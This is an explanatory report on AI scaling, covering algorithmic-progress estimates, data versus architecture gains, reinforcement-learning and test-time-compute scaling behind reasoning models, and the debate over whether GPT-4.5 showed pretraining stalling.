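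Ho and colleagues made the standard historical estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). From models released between 2012 and 2023, they found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Their later work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts the gain at about sixfold. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score and assumes

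capability = k × log₁₀(compute) + b

where k is the gain from ten times the compute with an unchanged recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. A rise in b over time is algorithmic progress.

The result depends heavily on k, and the estimate of k comes from only 12 models in three generations of Llama. Suppose a new model scores 8 points higher than an older one trained with the same compute. If k is 10 points, the better recipe has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.8, or 6.3. If k is 16 points, the multiplier is only 3.2.

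Tracking the model trained with the least compute at each capability level gives much higher rates. An informal analysis of this kind for 2023 to 2025 found a median of 16-fold a year across levels and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Rates for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which suggests that a few unusual models can dominate the results. Ho and colleagues tried the same approach, got a median of about tenfold and considered it unreliable.

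Critics argue that the method rewards developers for beating wasteful predecessors. Many researchers think Meta and xAI used sheer compute to make up for weaker methods in Llama 3 405B and Grok 3. But leaving those models out barely changed the estimates, so wasteful predecessors cannot be the main explanation for them. Later developers can also tune their models to known tests or train them on the answers of stronger models, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. These effects are harder to remove from the estimates.

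Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, which saves compute whatever the model is used for. But it also reasons at length before answering, which uses more compute per answer.

How quickly developers catch up with the frontier affects how soon a dangerous ability will spread, but a high rate of catching up doesn't show that the frontier is advancing equally fast. Jared Kaplan was describing progress at the frontier when he wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities.

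### Better data or better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to identify the source of the gains. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different pairings of recipe and collection with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The collections range from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to far larger ones that other models had filtered for usefulness. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on any one text would favour models trained on similar text.

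At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, while improvements in model recipes over the same period helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The gains were mostly independent, so a team could get most of either gain without the other. This result fits DeepSeek's emphasis on data quality, and it suggests that curating text deserves more staff than its modest reputation in research implies.

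But the experiment is very small, and DeepSeek-V3 used about 330,000 times as much compute. Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so they benefit most from careful filtering. Large models can absorb more of it, and strict filtering would make them train on the same pages many times. Some of the newer collections were also filtered with classifiers trained to pick out text that improves performance, which may make those collections look better on a benchmark than they are. Patel and Han did not test artificial text, which could determine how long data keeps improving once human writing runs short.

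They also warn that 3.7 understates the value of work on models. Much of that work keeps large runs from breaking down, or lets them fit in memory and finish in reasonable time. A trial at 10¹⁹ FLOP measures almost none of this benefit.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below even the 2024 estimate of threefold. The studies measured performance differently, but part of the gap could come from methods whose benefit grows with compute.

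An improvement that multiplies efficiency by the same amount at every scale shifts the loss curve without changing its slope, while one that makes the curve steeper saves a larger factor of compute as runs grow. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^−0.16 with the old method and C^−0.18 with the new one, where C is compute in multiples of a starting point at which the two losses are equal. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^(0.18/0.16), or C^1.125. The saving is therefore C^0.125, which is 1.8-fold at 100 times the starting compute and 5.6-fold at a million times.

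In Tian and colleagues' experiments, mixture of experts saves a larger multiple of compute in larger runs. DeepMind's correction of OpenAI's 2020 scaling rule also saves a larger multiple as runs grow.

This complicates the hope, or fear, that ideas can replace compute. Some people expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. In many models of that process, the outcome depends on

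r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

and progress accelerates if r is high enough. Researchers estimate r from a period when training runs were growing quickly. If efficiency rose partly because old ideas paid off more in larger runs, the estimate is too high for a world where compute stands still.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous one, so compute has little time to grow between measurements. In his invented example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the previous year's methods, a gain of about 3.3-fold. At the previous year's budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods give a 2.5-fold gain, so progress is slower but doesn't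 disappear. The companies could check this by publishing both figures.

Even if Davidson is right about the measurement, researchers still need compute to find out which ideas work at scale. DeepSeek had enough chips to make mixture of experts worthwhile, and it published what it learned. Any rival with ten times the compute could then use the same design in a larger run, where it saves even more compute.

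## OpenAI's o1: scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Both are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning (RL) to work through a problem at length before answering. Before o1, almost all the growth in training compute had gone into pretraining. o1 gave developers two more ways to use compute. They could do more RL during training, or have the model reason for longer each time someone used it. Both methods soon became more important, as reports spread that larger pretraining runs were bringing weak gains.

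The scores below come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and are based on one attempt per question. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without this training.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics (expert questions) | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
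| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

The gains were large in mathematics and physics but much smaller in biology. On some writing tasks, human reviewers did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

### Training on answers a program can check

OpenAI did not publish its training method. DeepSeek gave the first detailed account of such training with R1, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a similar procedure with exact settings. The researchers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of worked reasoning. At each reinforcement learning step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of 48 mathematics problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per solution. A program compares only the final answer with the known one, giving +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. For coding problems, the program runs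 the model's code against tests.

The training program then subtracts the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is −0.5, so each right solution scores +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The update makes the tokens in right solutions more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model which steps were good. According to OpenAI, over many updates o1 learned to detect its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

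If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it in at least 90% of attempts.

### What o1's two charts show

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question American mathematics exam. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to think about each problem. The compute axes are logarithmic, and in both charts the points rise in roughly a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

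OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, inferred from the spacing that each chart covers about a hundredfold range. By his estimate, using 100 times as much compute for RL raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 17 points per tenfold increase. Using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

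According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI trained o1's successor, o3, with more than ten times as much RL compute. Ord found nearly the same slope in a later OpenAI chart covering both models, where accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased ten-thousandfold. Pretraining loss doesn't measure gains like these, because RL takes place after pretraining.

A model can also use more inference compute by attempting a problem many times. o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. The full 19-point gain took about a thousand times the compute per question. Extra attempts help most when there is a reliable way to pick the right one. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 trained further on programming scored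 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

### When more thinking beats a larger model

A month before o1's release, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared giving a model more inference compute with using a larger model. A version of Google's PaLM 2 used the extra compute on 500 competition mathematics questions, either to revise its answers or to run a search guided by a second model that scored each step. The larger model, about 14 times the size, answered each question once.

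A fair comparison has to give both models the same total compute for training and use. Let M be the ratio of the models' sizes, D the number of pretraining tokens and T the number of tokens the large model will write for users. The small model can then write k tokens for every one from the large model, where

k = M + 3(D/T)(M − 1)

The second term is the training compute saved by not building the larger model, spread over all the answers. With M = 14, a lightly used small model (T = 0.16D) can generate about 258 tokens for each token from the larger model. A heavily used small model (T = 22D) can generate only about 16, because the saving is spread over more answers.

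Extra thinking helped more than a larger model on easy and medium questions, and also when use was light. The larger model did better on hard questions or under heavy use, and on the hardest questions extra thinking helped the small model very little. The best way to use the compute also depended on difficulty. Revising one answer worked best for easy questions, while harder ones also needed several fresh attempts. Choosing the method to suit the question matched the results of the usual approach, picking the best of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

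The comparison somewhat favours the small model. Snell and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts without counting that compute, and they did not let the large model think for longer. They also did not train the small model with large-scale RL, as OpenAI did with o1, so their results are weak evidence of how well a trained reasoning model would use the same number of tokens. But the formula still applies. A larger model costs the developer more in training and in every answer, while longer thinking adds cost only when people use the model.

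### Scaling curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether RL follows a scaling law. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of answers it got right, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

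R₀ is the starting score, C is RL compute, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In the largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, B was about 1.7. At that value, the model has made 2% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid, so nearly all the improvement happens within a hundredfold range of compute. Pretraining loss, by contrast, fell steadily over eight orders of magnitude of compute in OpenAI's 2020 study.

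The difference arises partly because the S-curve tracks a score, which can't exceed 100%, while pretraining laws track loss. Well past its midpoint, the S-curve becomes a power law plus a constant, like the pretraining formulas with an irreducible loss. But a power law fitted to the first half of the run put the ceiling too high, at 100%, or at 74% when the researchers left out more of the early data. The actual score levelled off near 65%, close to the S-curve's prediction of 64.5%.

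A ceiling is specific to a model, set of problems and training recipe, and a team can raise it. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how to average the loss, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. When the researchers reversed one choice at a time in the final recipe, the ceiling usually changed by no more than their two-point margin of error.

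A team that compares recipes after a short run may therefore pick the one that improves fastest at first but levels off lowest, so it should estimate each recipe's ceiling before choosing. As a model nears its ceiling, the team can also see that more chips will help little until it changes the model, the problems or the method.

The forecasts extrapolate much less far than pretraining forecasts do. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from the first half, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* likewise describes the method as predicting the end of a training job from its early scores. The method helps a team decide whether to continue a run, but is much less useful for planning a model a thousand times more expensive.

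### What researchers learned in 2026

In July 2026, a study of chess connected the two kinds of scaling law. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their law has the form

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

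The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The second term adds g points for every tenfold increase in RL. The slope g was larger for models that had pretrained on more games, so better pretraining made later RL more productive. This straight line approximates the middle of an S-curve, and o1's charts probably show the middle of one too.

Shen and colleagues used the law to estimate how to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1, had used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The percentages from chess may not apply to language models, but a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also gained faster from RL when its pretraining was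 better.

RL greatly improved the models' first attempt at a puzzle but, in the larger models, hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. More pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) derived both the S-curve and the straight line from a simplified theory in which RL shifts a model towards some reasoning strategies and away from others. The fitted curves predicted later training more accurately with some RL problems and test topics than with others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. Researchers may therefore be able to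 fit tuning rules for RL like those DeepSeek fitted for pretraining.

Companies also describe their own RL as predictable. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it designed the RL for its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, so that performance would keep improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute over thousands of steps. Meta claimed "smooth, predictable gains" for Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). Neither claim shows how far ahead the company can forecast.

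### Ord's case that RL is inefficient

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord argues that RL gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

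In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. Identifying one token from a large vocabulary takes about 16 bits without prior knowledge. A trained model already predicts much of the text, so it gains only about 3 bits per token. This matches the loss of large models, which is about 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token.

In RL with right-or-wrong rewards, the model gets at most one bit of information from each attempt. An attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. Ord guesses that tasks at the limit of what o3 could do took about a million tokens, which makes the gap about a hundred times larger. The model averages a full bit per attempt only when it has an even chance of success. If it succeeds one time in ten, the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because most attempts end in an expected failure,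 which provides little information.

Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits on information, not measures of how much a model learns. Knowing whether a program works may be worth far more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty web comment. Developers can also reward partial success. He reconciles the argument with RL's evident success by suggesting that RL develops narrow skills deeply, while pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody specifically chose.

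RL can improve skills outside its training problems, but the evidence is mixed, so a developer can't assume that it will. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding coding problems improved Qwen's coding but not its performance on every task.

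Ord also estimated how much RL compute is needed to match other kinds of scaling. From OpenAI's charts, he concluded that increasing RL compute 10 times gives about the same gain as increasing inference compute 3 times. Earlier work suggested that increasing inference compute 1,000 times gives about the same gain as increasing pretraining compute 100 times, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. He combined these figures to estimate that RL compute would have to increase about 1,000,000 times to produce that gain.

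Early increases in RL compute added little to the total because RL began as such a small part of training. Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought developers were close to that point and that further large gains from RL compute alone would be unaffordable.

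Ord's estimate of a million is much less certain than the point about rising costs. He read the slopes from charts that had no numbers on their compute axes and mostly covered one mathematics exam, then multiplied several rough conversions together. The estimate also assumes a fixed training recipe, but Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by changing the recipe. Shen and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in RL helps more when pretraining is better.

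### The acceleration after 2024

Despite these limits, the best models improved faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. After the first o1 models, the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on it, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning training. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5 scored about 138 two years later. The best reasoning models rose from 137, for o1-mini in September 2024, to 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. About 12 of those points came in the eight months after Ord's essay, so progress had not slowed by then.

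This is strong evidence against a general slowdown but weaker evidence about RL itself. Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so it is largely comparing an earlier period with a later one. Pretraining methods and data were also improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1.

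The April 2026 report found faster progress on three of four measures: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and METR's estimate of the length of task AI can complete half the time. Progress on the fourth, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, did not accelerate. The three measures with faster progress rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their RL. This fits Ord's prediction that gains would be narrower, even though overall progress did not slow.

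### Where the money and people went

Pretraining needs a large collection of text, while RL needs problems with reliable answers and, for agents, environments to act in. An environment might be a copy of an online shop with a program that checks whether the model placed the right order. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), about an Alibaba model that operates computers, describes large cloud systems that run many such tasks at once. The model's developers refresh the tasks and fine-tuning examples between training runs to focus on what the latest model still gets wrong, so some of the spending on RL recurs with every new generation of models.

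*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides agentic training data into tasks, environments and recorded attempts, and finds that a single total isn't enough to predict which division of the budget works best. Checking the model's work also uses compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a simple right-or-wrong reward takes little compute but gives a weak signal, while a model that grades each step gives a better signal but requires more inference.

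Companies publish little about what they spend on these things, but Meta's reorganisation gives some idea of the priorities. Its deal with Scale AI gave it a stake in a supplier of training data, much of it made by people. Meta also has a unit that works alongside its main laboratory on what a memo quoted by Fortune called a "data engine" for improving its models.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also changed how chips were used. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated solutions and only 16 updated the model. Most of the hardware was therefore doing inference, the same kind of work as serving customers. Companies that build up serving capacity can in principle use it for RL when customer demand is low.

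A company can spread the cost of RL training, environments and human-made examples over all of a model's users. Thinking tokens, repeated attempts and any model that chooses among the attempts add to the cost of every use. The first version of R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and the May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so writing 12,000 tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations, 24 times as many as a direct answer of 500 tokens. At that rate, 3.7 billion such problems would take as much compute as DeepSeek used to pretrain the underlying model.

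A company with many users therefore has a reason to pay for more RL if it shortens the thinking needed for the same result. Suppose it spends $100 million on RL and $2 billion a year on thinking tokens. If Ord's exchange rate is right, increasing RL tenfold would cost another $900 million but cut spending on thinking tokens by two-thirds, saving about $1.3 billion a year. The next tenfold increase would cost another $9 billion and save about $440 million a year.

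## GPT-4.5 and the claim that pretraining had stalled

While OpenAI was scaling up reinforcement learning in autumn 2024, it was also preparing its largest pretrained model so far, code-named Orion. In November, several news outlets reported that Orion had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. Many commentators concluded that scaling had "hit a wall", but they meant three different things. Some meant that loss had stopped following the predicted curve, others that loss was still falling but the improvement helped users less, and others that a larger pretraining run was no longer the best way to spend money. The evidence for the third claim is much stronger than the evidence for the first.

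### The reports of November 2024

The Information broke the story on 9 November, relying on people inside OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's summary, *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tried Orion found it better than the company's existing models, but the gain was smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In a passage quoted by Dataconomy, the report attributes the doubts about Orion's coding to a single OpenAI employee. OpenAI had also formed a "foundations team" to work out how to keep improving its models as new training text ran short.

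Bloomberg followed within days, in an article that TechCentral republished. All its sources were anonymous.

| Model | What Bloomberg reported | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Orion | Missed the performance OpenAI wanted, and did poorly on unfamiliar coding questions | Two people |
| Google's next Gemini | Fell short of internal expectations | Three people |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Ran into difficulties in development | Two people |
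| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Beat the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost called for | One of the two |

Insiders at three companies told similar stories, and Anthropic never released a model called Claude 3.5 Opus, so the disappointment was probably real. The insiders talked about test scores, coding and what their companies had hoped for, but none is reported to have mentioned loss.

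Those hopes depended on which earlier step Orion was compared with. By OpenAI's numbering, GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, but Orion used only about 10 times as much as GPT-4, so one would expect a smaller improvement. Bloomberg's sources more fairly compared Orion's gain with the half-version step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and still found it smaller.

The Information also reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20% of its training, which seems to be about what the scaling curve would have predicted. A fifth of Orion's training already used about twice as much compute as all of GPT-4's, and a large model partway through a run, with its learning rate still high, should be roughly at GPT-4's level by then. Dataconomy took the report as a bad sign, reasoning that the remaining 80% was unlikely to add much. But finishing the run multiplies the compute by five, which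 cuts the loss by a further 8% under OpenAI's 2020 law.

### Sutskever's statements in 2024

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). He said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that now "we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again".

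People took this seriously because Sutskever had argued for scale so early. But he gave no figures and didn't say whether the "results" were losses, benchmark scores or something else. He was also building a company around an alternative approach. Hu and Tong's other sources described delays and disappointing outcomes at several laboratories, and the article mentions hardware failures and power shortages among the causes. Such problems can ruin a training run but are little evidence about whether scaling laws hold.

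At the NeurIPS research conference in December, Sutskever argued more specifically that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while the supply of text does not (transcript by CEOInterviews). He called data the fossil fuel of AI. According to a news account reproduced in Low (2024), he added that existing data could still take AI further. This forecast about supply depends on how much text remains and how well artificial text can replace it, and did not imply that any scaling curve had already departed from its trend.

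### The model itself

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Under the company's convention, a full version number stands for about 100 times the compute, and half a version for about 10 times. The training run was too big for any one of OpenAI's chip clusters, so engineers had to spread it over several. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarises a team discussion from that April, including a rare bug in a basic summing operation that took a long time to track down.

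In the discussion, the team said that test loss was predictable and that a small reduction in it had given the model better common sense and a better grasp of nuance. As with GPT-4, they measured this loss mainly on OpenAI's own code. They also said that data, rather than compute, had become the limit for parts of the run, and estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn. They expected future progress to come from many improvements of 10% or 20% in how much a model learns from each token. About 24 gains of 10% would together match the effect of ten times as much text.

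The scores in this table are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). o3-mini was a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
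| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with a large lead in factual knowledge. It quadrupled GPT-4o's score in mathematics without any training in long reasoning, but a much smaller model with that training scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did better than the smaller model on freelance programming.

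OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 15 and 10 times its prices for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. It warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. In April 2025, when it introduced the cheaper GPT-4.1, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the paid interface for developers, and it did so in July.

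### Did loss stop following the curve?

Nobody published evidence that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's team said it had not, but OpenAI gave neither a forecast for GPT-4.5 nor its final loss, so outsiders had to rely on the team's word for more than a year and a half.

That changed in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A base model has been through pretraining only. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a barely lower loss than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, while GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. The big pretraining run for GPT-4.5 therefore did reduce the loss.

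The data don't show whether loss fell by as much as OpenAI had forecast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining never stalled, but would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of dates. Only a plot against compute would test the scaling law. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by about 11% even when the model predicts the text equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart understates progress since GPT-4. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

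Apart from GPT-4.5, the models OpenAI released from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 had pretraining hardly better than GPT-4's, which helps explain why so many people believed that pretraining had stalled. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining in this period and failed, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On that account, the problem was execution at one company. The timing fits, since Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss at OpenAI began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026. But gw offers this as a default explanation, and OpenAI has not published enough to test it.

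### Was a lower loss worth less to users?

People who tried GPT-4.5 often had trouble saying what had improved. In OpenAI's own comparisons, testers preferred it to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of questions, depending on the type. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that "everything is a little bit better" but in ways that were hard to point to, according to Dow Jones' *OpenAI unveils new ChatGPT 4.5 model* (2025). The review *On GPT-4.5* praises its writing and taste but advises against using it for code or reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

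Coding mattered most commercially. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

Still, the improvement was about as large as past trends implied. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months of 2024. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Meta's methods had little time to change between them, so differences in their benchmark scores mostly reflect compute. Extending this trend to ten times GPT-4's compute put GPT-4.5 on or above it. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's models gain from compute at the same rate as Meta's. It also attributes gains from two years of better data and methods to scale, so it may overstate the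 effect of compute. But it suggests that people were disappointed partly because they expected more than the trend implied.

The launch scores may also understate the value of a better base model. OpenAI argued at the time that stronger pretraining would give later reasoning models a better foundation, and Shen and colleagues' chess experiments later supported the idea. A user comparing two chatbots in February 2025 could not have seen that benefit, only a modest improvement at ten or more times the price, so the complaint was reasonable from that user's position.

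### Was a larger run the best use of money?

Scaling up pretraining was almost certainly not the best use of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. The exact saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data.

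OpenAI's own models show the same thing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores appear to be on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-4.5 scored 138. If so, GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, improved on GPT-4o by half as much as o3 did, and o3's gain came mostly from reinforcement learning.

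GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first full version to depart from the convention. Following it would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less training compute than it had for GPT-4.5, which was probably its earlier attempt at a GPT-5. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but reinforcement learning on a larger model makes every experiment slower and more expensive, and the company was under pressure from Anthropic's success in coding. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this influenced the decision.

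Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. Post-training was easy to scale only while it used a small share of training compute, and by one estimate the compute spent on it was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the forecast hasn't been checked.

### The sceptics

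Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had argued since 2022 that scaling laws were only observed regularities and that better word prediction need not bring reliable reasoning or truthfulness. In April 2024 he wrote that language models were reaching diminishing returns, and he treated that November's reports as confirmation. Dario Amodei was betting that scaling would keep working, but he agreed that the laws were only regularities. "They're not laws of the universe", he said on a podcast quoted by Bloomberg. GPT-4.5 also supported Marcus's point about truthfulness, since it still gave false answers to 37% of SimpleQA's questions, compared with 62% for GPT-4o.

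Contrary to the prediction of a general slowdown, the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose faster after GPT-4.5 than before it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had also expected a slowdown, telling Bloomberg in 2024 that very fast progress "just wasn't sustainable". Marcus can fairly reply that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and that his doubts were about pretraining alone.

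Yann LeCun argues that predicting text cannot lead to human-level intelligence because text carries too little information about the physical world. This objection does not depend on whether the loss forecasts are right. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. That is around 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a very large model. LeCun has also doubted that such models can really reason or plan, but their later results in mathematics are strong evidence against that view. Neither those results nor a lower loss on text or code would establish whether the models can learn to handle the physical world as a child does.

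Sara Hooker, who used to run the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2025 that more compute no longer reliably produces a better model, since small new models often beat much larger old ones. GPT-5's apparent success on a smaller compute budget than GPT-4.5's is a good example. But this compares models built with different methods. A small model built with a new method can beat a large older one, while a larger model built with the new method can beat both. Hooker's argument is stronger against rules that judge a model's danger by its compute than against the claim that a fixed recipe improves with scale.

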